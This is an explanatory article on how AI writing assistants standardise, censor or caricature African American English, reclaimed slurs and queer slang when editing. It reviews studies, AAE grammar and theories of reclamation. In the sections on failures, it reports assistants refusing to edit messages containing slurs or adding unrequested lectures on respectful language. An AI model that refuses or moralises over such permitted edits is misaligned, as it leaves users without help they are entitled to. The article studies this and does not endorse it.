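# How writing assistants handle dialect, reclaimed slurs and in-group speech when rewriting

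## What happens when a writing assistant edits community speech

An AI writing assistant is a program that corrects, polishes or rewrites a user's text. Most assistants now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. Editing is one of their main uses. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot, in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter asked for edits to a text.

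People ask writing assistants to edit more than formal office prose. Some of their writing is in African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. Some uses the slang of queer communities or a slur that the writer's own community has reclaimed. Assistants can damage such writing while appearing to improve it.

Take two invented messages. A woman texts her cousin:

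> Auntie been told you she don't be home Sundays. She at church all day, so ain't no point calling befor six.

A lesbian writes to an old friend, who is also a lesbian:

> Happy birthday to the dyke who took me to my first Pride when I was a baby gay. Ten years later your still my favorite bad influence.

Two women each paste a message into a writing assistant and add "make this better". The messages are written the way the women talk to people they love, except for one mistake in each that its writer would want fixed. The text to a cousin has "befor", and the birthday greeting has "your" for "you're".

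### Four ways the edit can go wrong

The assistant may turn the dialect into Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in US schools and expected in formal writing. The cousin receives: "Auntie told you she isn't home on Sundays. She's at church all day, so there's no point in calling before six." The edit corrects the spelling and keeps the facts nearly right, but the message no longer sounds like family. It also loses the meaning of "been told you", which, with the stress on "been", means that Auntie told her long ago and she has no excuse for forgetting.

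Language models can favour Standard American English (SAE) when they continue a text written in African American English (AAE). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole set of tweets, all six gave SAE continuations a higher probability than AAE ones, even when the opening was in AAE. Results were more mixed when the researchers asked the models outright to pick the better continuation. Google's Gemma-3 chose the AAE version 63.4% of the time after an AAE opening, and a DeepSeek model split about evenly. These figures do not measure how often assistants standardise a text they are editing, because an editor can leave the writer's wording alone.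 Older correction tools standardise wording often enough to annoy people. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 Black American users, several of whom described autocorrect undoing their wording in texts to friends. One expected "fleek", as in "on fleek" (perfect), to bring up the suggestion "flake".

In the birthday message, the assistant is more likely to change a single word. It may change "The dyke who took me to my first Pride" to "the amazing woman who took me to my first Pride", or censor the word as "d***", without being asked to do either. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini thousands of sentences containing slurs, taboo words and slang, and asked it only to paraphrase them. The model changed the opening of one sentence from "Hey" and the f-word to "Hello, individual".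 Linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Of the originals they rated derogatory, 58.9% had paraphrases they rated informal or formal. Of the originals they rated informal, a class that included slang and dialect grammar, only 51.8% kept that rating when paraphrased.

Paraphrasing requires new words, unlike improving, so a model is likely to replace more words in this test than when asked to "make this better". Ferrara and colleagues chose sentences for the expressions in them, regardless of who was speaking, and their rating scale classes slurs as "derogatory", with no category for friendly use. They showed that the model removes such words unasked, but not whether it would keep one in a birthday greeting.

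Sometimes the assistant refuses to edit text containing slurs, or it fixes "your" and adds a paragraph about respectful language. Outright refusals were rare in the paraphrasing experiment, at 232 out of 70,041, or about one in 300. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) found that refusal rates varied widely between models. Asked to polish messages from a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B declined 7.5% of them, nearly all at the hostile end, while three of Alibaba's Qwen models declined at most 0.1% of any collection. When the request told Llama to keep the writer's exact tone, its refusals fell to 1.1%. These are small models, and the Llama and GPT models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading assistants of late 2026. The difference between models given identical requests is more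 useful than the rates themselves.

In the last, opposite kind of failure, the assistant notices the dialect or slang and exaggerates it. It writes "Chile, Auntie done been told you she don't never be home on no Sundays, ya feel me?" or adds "yaaas queen" to the birthday message. Basoah and colleagues saw something similar when they had participants write a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, then told ChatGPT to continue it in the same tone and vernacular. In one continuation, ChatGPT promised "the 411 on Jamie Foxx" and urged the reader to "stay woke". One participant gave the continuation she received an "A for effort", and another said hers seemed to draw on "old 70's movies" with Black characters. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers compared continuations of 200 AAE openings from ordinary models and from models the researchers had adjusted.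 They flagged the ordinary models' continuations as exaggerated 35.2% of the time, against 5.1% for the adjusted models.

A model has more room for caricature when it continues a text or rewrites it into another language variety than when it makes a light edit, because it has to write new sentences. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT-4 was asked to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English and filled it with features of Nigerian Pidgin, although a Nigerian scholar would not write an abstract that way.

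### Dialect, register, slang and slurs

Part of the trouble is that several different things look alike in writing. A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a group of speakers, with its own grammar, pronunciation and words. The text to the cousin is in African American English (AAE), a dialect. "She don't be home" uses "be" for something habitual, and "she at church" leaves out "is" where AAE grammar permits it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) gives the similar examples "he be walking to school" and "she fun". It traces the evidence that AAE has its own system of rules, and is not a defective copy of another English, to linguist William Labov's 1972 work.

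Register is the style that suits a situation. The cousin's text is casual, but AAE is not casual by nature, and a preacher can give an entire solemn sermon in it. An editor that treats dialect as a low register will remove it whenever a user asks for a more serious tone.

Slang is informal vocabulary that usually changes quickly. "Baby gay", for someone who has only recently come out, is slang, but the sentence around it has the same grammar as any SAE sentence. People confuse slang with dialect in conversation, and some participants in the study by Basoah and colleagues called AAE itself "slang". An editor needs to distinguish the two because "correcting" a dialect changes the grammar of its sentences, while replacing a slang term changes only a word.

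"Dyke" is an example of in-group speech, which includes words and ways of talking whose meaning depends on the speaker and listener belonging to the same community. It is a slur, a word that disparages people for being members of a group. It is also a reclaimed slur, one that members of that group use among themselves or of themselves without contempt. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) classify a use as reclaimed if it expresses pride, camaraderie or shared identity among members of the community that took the word back, and as derogatory if it disparages or targets them. By these definitions, "dyke" is derogatory when a stranger shouts it from a car but reclaimed when the woman writes it in the birthday message.

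The greeting, the memory of Pride and the ten years of friendship all point to affection here, but an assistant seldom has proof of who is writing to whom. Software is bad at making this judgment. Chance and Chang ran eight LLM-based systems and an older toxicity scorer on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word, which members of the communities concerned had labelled. None reliably matched those labels. Those systems had to classify the posts. Editing is easier in one respect, because an assistant can fix "your" and leave the word where it is without judging the word.

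The remaining term is "standard", which people easily hear as "correct". Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, follow the linguist Ana Deumert in holding that a standard language differs from other norms because institutions enforce it. It is valid across regions, grammar books codify it, and people regard it as the best form of the language. Those facts describe its social standing and do not make its grammar more logical or complete. SAE has no form as short as "been told" for "told you long ago". One of Basoah and colleagues' interviewees asked "incorrect to who?" when objecting to spelling and grammar flags.

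Leaving dialect unchanged also has consequences. In the same interviews, several participants valued AI tools for making their emails sound professional, and one thought such help could get an applicant through the first screening for a job. Turning AAE into SAE helps writers who want it, but neither woman here asked for it.

### What the request leaves unsaid

"Make this better" is one of several kinds of request, and each leaves a different gap for the assistant to fill.

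| Request | What the user asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread | Correct spelling, grammar and punctuation | Whose grammar: SAE rules count "she at church" as an error, AAE rules do not |
| Improve | Make the text better, clearer or smoother | Better by what measure: more polished, warmer, funnier, more like the writer |
| Change audience or register | Make it fit a boss, a landlord, a court | Whether the new setting calls for SAE or only for a more formal tone |
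| Soften | Make it less angry or blunt | Whether a reclaimed word counts as harsh |
| Translate | Put it into another language or variety | What to do when the target has no match for "been told" or for a friendly "dyke" |

Users rarely tell the assistant who will read the text. The undergraduates' prompts in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) include "reword this" and "reword to make more sense", each followed by a passage but no mention of its audience.

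How much a model changes a message depends heavily on the wording of the request. Chen and Chen gave the same messages to several models under four instructions and measured the share of original tokens (words or pieces of words) missing from each rewrite. When asked to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, Qwen3-14B changed 3% of tokens and Llama-3.1-8B changed 6%. These shares rose to 10% and 36% when the models were asked to polish the message and keep its meaning, and to 29% and 63% when they were asked to make it sound more professional. When asked to polish the message while preserving its exact tone, Qwen changed only 2%, but Llama still changed 37%.

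A narrower request helps, but asking for one's tone back works only on some models. Chen and Chen did not select their messages for dialect, however, and a count of changed tokens can understate how much dialect is lost. Four small edits to the cousin's text ("been told" to "told", "don't be" to "isn't", "she" to "she's", and "ain't" to "there's") remove nearly all the AAE from it. A grammar-only request most directly invites those edits, even though it was the gentlest request in their comparison.

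OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists misunderstanding the task among the main risks. Its example is an assistant that deletes every file when a user says "clean up my desktop." It proposes that the assistant notice which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask when appropriate. An assistant told to "make this better" also has to assume what the user wants, and though the stakes are smaller, a mistake is harder to spot.

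### Where each failure can enter

In pretraining, the first stage of building an assistant, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. Platzgummer and colleagues point out that standardisation, through schooling and mass literacy, produced enough uniform text for this to work. Less text exists in non-standard varieties, and the people who assemble training sets often filter it out. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also tends to break unfamiliar spellings into fragments that carry little meaning. A model trained this way will assign SAE wording a higher probability than the alternatives almost everywhere. If much of the AAE in its training data comes from jokes and film dialogue, pretraining could also be a source of caricature.

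In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good answers. This teaches the model, which until then only predicted text, to respond to requests such as "make this better". If the examples mostly pair a casual draft with a formal revision, the model learns to make writing more formal when asked to improve it.

Preference training then moves the model toward outputs that people, or models imitating people, rate higher. If raters think SAE is better writing, or mark down any answer containing a slur, the model learns those preferences. This stage could therefore contribute to models standardising dialect, deleting words and refusing requests.

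Companies also write rules for the finished assistant. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and context can override the lowest tier, which it calls guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. An affectionate birthday message could lift a default against "dyke" by the same reasoning. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists a rule against hateful content "directed at protected groups", which a greeting between two lesbians does not break. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect these rules.

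Finally, many products run a moderation check, in which a separate model screens the user's input, the assistant's output or both. Google's ShieldGemma, one of the systems that Chance and Chang audited, returns the probability that a text violates a written policy, and they counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. Microsoft's content filter sorts text into severity levels, and its "low" level, one step above "safe", includes some slurs that appear in dictionaries and research papers. A check on the input can stop the birthday message before the model edits it, and a check on the output can replace a good edit with a warning, but neither would change "she at church" to "she's at church".

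A writer who receives a refusal usually cannot tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. Chen and Chen ran the models themselves, with a one-line instruction to be a helpful writing assistant, and described no separate filter, so Llama's refusals in their experiment most likely came from its training.

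## African American English: telling grammar from error

An editor needs to know some AAE grammar to fix "befor" in the text to the cousin but leave "she at church" alone. Five features of AAE look like mistakes to a reader who knows only SAE. Correcting them changes how the writer sounds or what the sentence means, depending on the feature.

### Five features and what a correction loses

"He be working" means that he works regularly. It can be true while he is asleep on his day off, when "he is working" is false. Linguists call this habitual "be", and Standard American English has no verb form that matches it exactly. Lisa Green's *-ing as an Agreement Marker in African American English* (2007) compares it with the simple present. "Bruce work on old Thunderbirds" can mean that Bruce is able to work on them, even if he has never touched one. "Bruce be working on old Thunderbirds" can only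 mean that he does so from time to time. With "know", habitual "be" can describe repeated behaviour. "Dee be knowing how to fix washing machines" means that Dee keeps showing the skill, by repairing machines or giving advice about parts, while "Dee knows how to fix washing machines" means only that Dee has the skill.

The rule excludes some sentences. APiCS's *Survey chapter* on AAE, part of an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, treats "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as grammatical because pools in many churches are there. It treats the same sentence about one particular pool as ungrammatical because that pool's location is fixed and so doesn't recur.

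AAE speakers can leave out "is" and "are", as in "Dee running", but they cannot leave out habitual "be". According to Green, they also have to use a form of the ordinary verb for past tense ("Dee was running") or emphasis ("Dee IS running"), and they keep it in "I'm" and "it's". Adding "is" to "Dee running" preserves the meaning but loses the writer's voice. Rewriting "Dee be running" as "Dee is running" changes the meaning from a habitual action to one happening now.

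Completive "done" comes before a verb and marks an event as already over. "Sue done sung that song" means Sue has already sung it. An editor who removes "done" as clutter and writes "Sue sang that song" loses the sense of "already". "Done" also combines with habitual "be", so "Sue be done sung" means Sue has usually already sung by then.

Stressed "been", which linguists write as BIN, places something in the distant past, as in "been told you". "Dee BIN running" can mean that Dee started running long ago and is still going, or that Dee took up running long ago and still runs from time to time. The usual correction, "Dee has been running", loses the sense of "long ago", because it could also describe someone who set off five minutes ago.

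Ordinary spelling does not show the stress, so a reader has to work out from context which "been" the writer means. The stressed form is scarce even in recorded speech. *Range in the Use and Realization of BIN in African American English* (Green, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports only 20 examples in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of more than 220 interviews with AAE speakers. A model trained mainly on written text probably has few examples to learn this marker from.

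In negative concord, several negative words express a single negation. "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems". An editor who wrongly assumes that the negatives cancel out will change "ain't no point calling" to mean that there is a point in calling. A careful correction usually keeps the facts but can weaken the emphasis. APiCS translates "Don't no game last all night" as "Not a single game lasts all night", which is more emphatic than "No game lasts all night".

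Many of these sentences contain "ain't", which has no single SAE equivalent. "He ain't leaving" means "he isn't leaving", "he ain't left" can mean "he hasn't left", and "he ain't leave" means "he didn't leave". Replacing every "ain't" with "isn't" produces sentences that are wrong in both varieties.

### A test for feature or typo

These rules let an editor separate many dialect features from typos by asking four questions about any form that looks wrong:

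1. Does AAE grammar allow this form in this position?
2. Does its AAE meaning fit the rest of the message?
3. If the spelling is odd, does it follow a pronunciation or a common online habit?
4. Does the writer use the same form, or other AAE features, elsewhere in the text?

A form that passes the first two tests is probably grammar, and the editor should leave it. "She at church" passes because it is in the present tense, needs no emphasis and doesn't have "I" or "it" as its subject.

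The third question matters because unusual spelling is often deliberate. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) describes a distinction between spellings that reflect speech, such as "workin", and purely written ones, such as "2night". Either kind can make a writer seem younger or more relaxed, so correcting it changes the impression she gives. "Befor" doesn't reflect a special pronunciation or a common shorthand, and the writer spells everything else in the usual way, so it is almost certainly a typo.

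Some invented examples are harder:

| Text | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "She done done her homework" | Grammar | The first "done" means "already" and the second is the verb. It only looks like a repeated word. |
| "Give my book" | Probably grammar | AAE speakers can leave out "me" after "give" and "hand". |
| "He sick yesterday" | Missing word | The past tense needs "was". |
| "I tired" | Probably a typo | AAE speakers almost always keep "I'm". |
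| "She been be running" | Error | AAE does not combine stressed "been" with habitual "be". |
| "Your still my favorite" | Typo | Leaving out "are" would give "you still my favorite". No rule produces "your". |
| "She be home by six tonight" | Unclear | One evening is not a habit, so she probably means "she'll be". The missing letters may be a slip or may follow her pronunciation. |
| "See you at tin" | Probably a typo | "Ten" and "tin" sound alike in AAE, but the spelling gives the reader a different word. |
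| "I been paid" | Unclear | It can mean "someone has paid me" or "I paid a long time ago". |

"I been paid" shows why an editor should sometimes ask what the writer means. If a tenant sends it to a landlord who is demanding rent, she most likely means that she paid long ago. Changing it to "I have been paid" would then mean that she received money instead of paying it. If the assistant can't tell which meaning is intended and cannot ask, it should leave the words alone and mention the doubt, because a leftover typo usually does less harm than a changed meaning.

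The first question can also get a wrong "no", because AAE varies by place and speaker. A form missing from an editor's list may still belong to the writer's dialect. In most descriptions, a singular noun such as "dog" needs an article, but APiCS cites a linguist who recorded "Dog got fleas", meaning "The dog's got fleas".

Models from 2025 could identify features of African American English fairly well when asked directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on 100 excerpts from CORAAL, asking about one defined feature at a time. With step-by-step reasoning and a prompt it wrote itself, Gemini found 98% of the excerpts containing a feature, averaged over five features, and 85% of its detections were correct. Without reasoning, only 57% of Gemini's detections were correct, compared with 61%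 of GPT-4.1 mini's.

In nearly all the false alarms, the models quoted real speech but misclassified it. For example, they labelled "we was" and "it was four of us" as missing "is" or "are". An editor that made this mistake would do no harm, because it would leave both phrases alone. False alarms over a missing "-s", as in "when he come down here", are riskier because they could lead an editor to leave a real slip uncorrected. One linguist supplied all the reference labels, and no AAE speaker checked them. The task also told the models what to look for, which a user who only asks an assistant to "make this better" does not do.

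### Lost meaning in the first rewriting tests

Recognising a feature is easier than conveying its meaning in another variety. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) tested translation between AAE and SAE, using AAE from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups. Four AAE speakers rewrote the texts in SAE, preserving meaning and tone as closely as they could, which produced 346 pairs. The researchers then had GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Flan-T5, a smaller Google model, translate in both directions. The AAE speakers rated a random sample of the results on five-point scales, and none of them rated any version of a text they had rewritten themselves.

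Raters found the models' SAE more human-like and closer to the intended variety than their AAE, except in the case of Flan-T5, which the researchers had trained on some of the pairs. But they also rated the SAE versions as straying further from the meaning and tone of the AAE originals than the AAE versions did from the SAE ones, so a rewrite could read well and still change the meaning. The models also removed offensive words, and removed more of them when rewriting AAE as SAE. This does not explain the lost meaning, because the same gap appeared in texts without offensive words.

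Several errors came from words that look familiar but work differently in AAE. "It" can function like SAE "there", so "It used to be broken controllers" means that there used to be broken controllers, but GPT-4 wrote "It used to be that controllers would break." "Been wilding since a juvi" meant since the speaker was a juvenile. ChatGPT translated it as "behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention", adding a detention that the original didn't mention. Flan-T5 left "he faded" unchanged in its SAE version, although the phrase meant that he was high. Another speaker used the n-word to refer to himself in a phrase meaning "let me know what is going on". GPT-4 changed the phrase to "inform someone", which removed the reference to the speaker.

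Deas and colleagues found that the models seemed to interpret "ain't", double negatives and habitual "be" correctly, but had more trouble with remote "been", existential "it" and slang. Their experiment is closer to editing than most, since the models had to rewrite a supplied text. But the task was to translate the text into SAE, which meant replacing the dialect. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date. The examples are still useful for testing a current assistant, because each has a fluent wrong answer that a careless reader would accept.

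A year later, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-3.5's replies to about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English, counting ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The Standard American English messages contained 295 such features and the replies to them 230, or 78%. The African American English messages contained 63 and the replies 2, or 3%. Replies kept 72% of the features for British English, 16% for Indian English and 2% for Jamaican English. Among the eight less prestigious varieties, replies tended to keep more features of those with more potential speakers, which suggests that the amount of training text plays a part.

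The 78% and 3% figures are not quite comparable. Some of the SAE features, such as the "-s" in "that helps", are hard to avoid in any SAE text, so a model that always wrote SAE would score well without adapting to anyone. A reply is also the model's own turn. A person in Boston who answers a letter from Lagos does not normally switch to Nigerian English, and nobody would call the answer a correction. An editor has much less excuse for changing the variety, because the text belongs to the user.

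Speakers of each variety also judged the replies. On average, they rated replies to the eight less prestigious varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping, 15% more condescending and 9% worse on comprehension of the message than replies to SAE and British English. AAE was a partial exception, as replies to it were no more stereotyping than replies to the two standard varieties and were among the least demeaning. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that developers may have worked on AAE in particular, but had no evidence of this. Speakers still found the replies to AAE less natural. Telling the models to imitate the writer's style increased stereotyping across the ten varieties.

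### Six models and 17,479 tweets

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, first posted in July 2026, tests the preference for SAE on far more text than earlier work. It starts with tweets that a previous project had linked to AAE speakers by estimating the writers' demographics. The researchers had Gemini-3-flash translate the tweets into SAE, then produced a translation back into AAE, which gave 17,479 triplets of original, SAE version and back-translation. Three AAE speakers on the team checked 2,000 examples and put semantic agreement at 83.0%, so some translations had changed the tweet's meaning.

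One test asked whether a model judges the same message differently in another dialect. Each of six open-weight models labelled the AAE and SAE versions as positive, neutral or negative. Call the original tweet *a*, its SAE version *s*, its back-translation *b*, and the model's label for a text *f*. Dialect Group Invariance (DGI) is the share of pairs that get the same label:

DGI = P[ *f*(*a*) = *f*(*s*) ]

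A poor translation can change the right label, and DGI would count that against the model. The conditional version, cDGI, therefore keeps only tweets whose label survives the round trip back into AAE:

cDGI = P[ *f*(*a*) = *f*(*s*) | *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*) ]

It also keeps only sentences that most annotators judged natural. A score of 1 means changing the dialect never changed the label.

Another test measured which dialect a model favours when it continues a text. The researchers cut each sentence into an opening and an ending, then compared the probabilities the model gave to the SAE and AAE endings. In outline, the log-probability bias (LP) is an average difference:

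LP = mean of [ log *p*(SAE ending | opening) − log *p*(AAE ending | opening) ]

A positive score means the model favours SAE. The last column shows how often the models picked the AAE ending after an AAE opening when the researchers asked them directly.

| Model | DGI | cDGI | LP | AAE ending picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.849 | 0.866 | 89.3 | 63.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.814 | 0.827 | 60.6 | 40.1% |
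| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 57.3 | 43.4% |
| Phi-3 | 0.780 | 0.792 | 70.8 | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 68.9 | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.468 | 0.525 | 34.9 | 44.6% |

Even on the filtered tweets, between 13% and 48% of labels changed with the dialect. The two worst scores, from DeepSeek and Llama, are hard to interpret because both models often gave different labels to two AAE versions of the same tweet. All three versions received the same label only about 30% of the time. When models are this inconsistent, some tweets pass the round-trip filter by chance, and the SAE label then differs for reasons unrelated to dialect.

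Which model appears most biased also depends on the measure. Gemma has the best consistency but the highest LP, while Llama has the worst consistency but the lowest LP. A model can treat the two dialects alike when classifying text and still strongly favour SAE when writing.

The multiple-choice results are the weakest evidence. When the researchers cut the sentences at a different point, Phi-4's rate of picking the AAE ending rose from 40.1% to 60.1%, and all six models picked AAE more than half the time. They explain that the ending from the other dialect then often repeats or drops a word where the two halves meet, so models avoid it for reasons unrelated to dialect. LP is better evidence because it barely moved under the same changes and stayed positive for every model.

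### Why negative concord matters most

The researchers sorted AAE features into four classes and calculated LP for each. All four classes produced a preference for SAE in all six models. The class containing negative concord, such as "ain't nobody" and "can't nobody", produced the strongest preference in every model. Markers before the verb also had fairly strong effects. Auxiliary and aspectual markers, which include habitual "be", had smaller ones.

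This is some evidence against the idea that models replace AAE because they do not understand it. Deas and colleagues had found that even the models of 2023 interpreted double negatives correctly, so a model can evidently understand a form and still replace it. Models could have learned to avoid double negatives from school grammar rules in their training text, though the study does not test this explanation. In the cousin's text, "ain't no point calling" is the phrase to check first after an edit.

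The size of the preference is less certain than its direction. Twitter users wrote the AAE endings, and a language model wrote the SAE ones, with tidy spelling. One of the paper's examples of a "corrected" dialect is a tweet that ends "when Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp". The SAE version fixes the capitals, "Then" and "Upp", none of which is AAE grammar. By the test above, an editor asked to proofread should fix at least "Then". Mistral may prefer the SAE ending partly because it is spelled correctly, or because another model wrote it. A cleaner comparison would fix the typos in the AAE ending and leave its grammar alone. Spelling is less likely to explain why negative concord had the strongest effect in all six models.

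Tweets are also a narrow sample of AAE. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* used recorded conversation and tested closed commercial models. The models used at least one of five AAE features in 5.0% to 7.5% of the turns they added to a conversation, compared with 14% for the human speakers. The researchers suspect that the gap comes from the training data and from reward models that score AAE lower. Both studies tested how models continue text rather than how they edit it.

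### Steering a model toward the writer's dialect

The same July 2026 study also tested a way to reduce the preference without retraining the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 7,000 AAE openings and their SAE counterparts, compared the activations at the end of each, and used the difference as a "dialect direction" for each layer. Adding some of that direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called activation steering, pushes the model toward the dialect of the opening.

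To choose the layers, they scrambled the model's representation of the AAE words and restored the original activations one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where restoring the activations had the most effect. For each of these layers, with activations *h* and dialect direction *d*, the change amounts to:

*h* → *h* + *β* · *w* · *d*

The weight *w* is larger for layers that mattered more, and *β* sets the overall strength. The researchers chose *β* for each model on 1,000 pairs and tested it on 2,000 others.

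They compared steering against two prompts. One told the model to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent in meaning, and the other gave four worked examples in which the right ending matched the opening's dialect. They also fine-tuned the models on endings that matched their openings, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. A lower LP means less preference for SAE.

| Model | LP, unchanged | LP, four examples | LP, fine-tuned | LP, steered | AAE ending picked, unchanged → steered |
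|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 48.2 | 39.3% → 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 70.8 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 32.6% → 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 29.5% → 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 60.8 | 43.8% → 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 42.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.9 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 27.6 | 41.3% → 65.4% |

Steering did best on every model, but it lowered LP by only 7% to 21%, so most of the preference remained. According to the paper's abstract, steering reduces bias 5 to 20 times more than prompting, which roughly matches its advantage in LP over the plain instruction. Compared with the four-example prompt, steering reduced LP only 1.2 to 5.3 times as much, and the two methods were close on Phi-3 and DeepSeek.

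The plain instruction was also a weak baseline, because it contained no request to keep the writer's dialect. In a separate check, the researchers asked for the "most stylistically consistent" ending, and four of the six models still picked SAE after an AAE opening 51% to 63% of the time. The researchers did not test the instruction a user would naturally give an editor, which is to fix the typos and leave the grammar alone.

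Human judgments favoured steering more clearly. Three AAE speakers compared steered and ordinary continuations without knowing which was which. The steered version matched the dialect better in 73.0% of their judgments, and the ordinary one did in 9.8%. They also found the steered version more natural, by 63.3% to 10.6%. The speakers belonged to the research team, but the blind comparison limits how much their hopes could affect the result.

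The side effects were mostly small. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Perplexity on Standard American English (SAE) text, which rises as a model gives the actual words lower probability, increased by less than 5% for five models and by 19.4% for Phi-3. At the highest strength tested, Phi-4 became much worse at SAE.

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so the company that runs a closed assistant could apply it, but users cannot. The company would have to decide when to switch it on, since the same person may want AAE in a text to a cousin and SAE in a cover letter. The human comparison left out posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms because models often refuse or rewrite them. It therefore offers no evidence that a steered model would keep a reclaimed slur.

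## Reclaimed slurs and queer slang: how speaker and audience change the meaning

The birthday greeting containing "dyke" can be affectionate from one writer and insulting from another, so an editor cannot judge the word by grammatical rules, as they can when checking "she at church" against the rules of AAE. Philosophers of language have argued for more than a decade about whether the friendly meaning comes from the word, the writer's attitude or the writer's membership of a group. The answer matters to an editor because an edit can keep one of these and lose another.

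### Four accounts of reclamation

The philosopher Robin Jeshion holds that reclamation gives a slur a second meaning, often while the old one survives. In her 2020 account, which Jusińska (2021) sets out in *Slur Reclamation*, some speakers break the word's conventions by using it in a new way, and others imitate them. In time the new use becomes a convention, either beside the old one or in its place.

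Jeshion distinguishes two common forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of the group use the word with open pride and present it to everyone as a fitting name for themselves. "Queer" is the standard example. In insular reclamation, members use the word mainly to express camaraderie among themselves in the face of oppression and do not offer it to outsiders. Jeshion's examples are the n-word and the b-word. The distinction explains why a straight lecturer can teach "queer theory" but a white lecturer cannot greet Black students with the n-word.

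Reclaiming a word can also change its meaning, as happened with "queer". In the 1980s it was a common and hurtful slur for gay and trans people. At New York's 1990 Pride parade, activists handed out a flyer headed "Queers Read This", which urged readers to adopt the word as resistance. According to Jusińska, the activists wanted it to unite people of many sexualities and genders and did not mean it as a synonym for "gay" or "lesbian". Much of the public took it as one anyway, and today most people understand it as an umbrella term. An editor who changes "queer" to "gay" for a plainer style may narrow what the writer said about herself.

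Jeshion's distinction classifies words, but some words don't fit neatly into one category. Lesbians hold public Dyke Marches, which looks like pride reclamation. But a straight colleague who introduces someone as "our office dyke" is likely to offend, as insular reclamation predicts. An editor would therefore learn little about the birthday greeting by looking up "dyke" in a list of pride words and insular words.

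Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore raise an objection to any theory that gives a reclaimed slur a second meaning. Anyone can use "bank" to mean a riverside or a financial institution. If the b-word also had a friendly meaning, they argue, anyone should be able to use it that way, but not everyone can.

Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, argues that the reclaimed meaning contains a hidden "we". What "we" can refer to depends on the groups the speaker belongs to. A woman who says "We get paid less than men" can be talking about women in general, but a man can't use the sentence that way. Ritchie applies this to a woman who says she is going out with her "b-words" tonight. With either meaning, she is saying that she is going out with women. The old meaning adds that they are despicable for being women, while the reclaimed meaning adds, roughly,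 "We women are laudable for being women." A man who says the same sentence is not part of "we women", so he can't express the reclaimed meaning, and his listeners are likely to hear the old one.

The pronoun has to be plural, because a woman can use the word warmly even on a day when she thinks badly of herself. She praises the group without claiming any particular merit for herself.

The hardest cases for this account are outsiders whom a group treats as insiders, such as a white man whose Black friends accept the n-word from him. Ritchie suggests that the man may count as a member for that conversation, or that he may literally utter a slur but his friends take no offence because they know what he means. Neither explanation helps an editor decide where the group ends. A trans man who lived for years as a lesbian may still call his old friends dykes, and they may disagree about whether he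 is still part of the "we".

Claudia Bianchi's 2014 account explains reclaimed slurs without giving the word a second meaning. A speaker who reclaims a slur echoes the people who use it in contempt and makes clear that she rejects their contempt, much as an ironic speaker does. Jusińska retells Bianchi's example of two gay friends, Al and Bob, discussing their new colleague Tom. Al says he is sure that Tom is an "f-word", which tells Bob that Tom is gay while mocking the idea that gay people deserve contempt. Group membership matters here as evidence of the speaker's attitude. Al's being gay makes it fairly clear that he rejects the contempt, but someone who overhears an outsider use the word cannot be sure, even if the outsider rejects it just as firmly.

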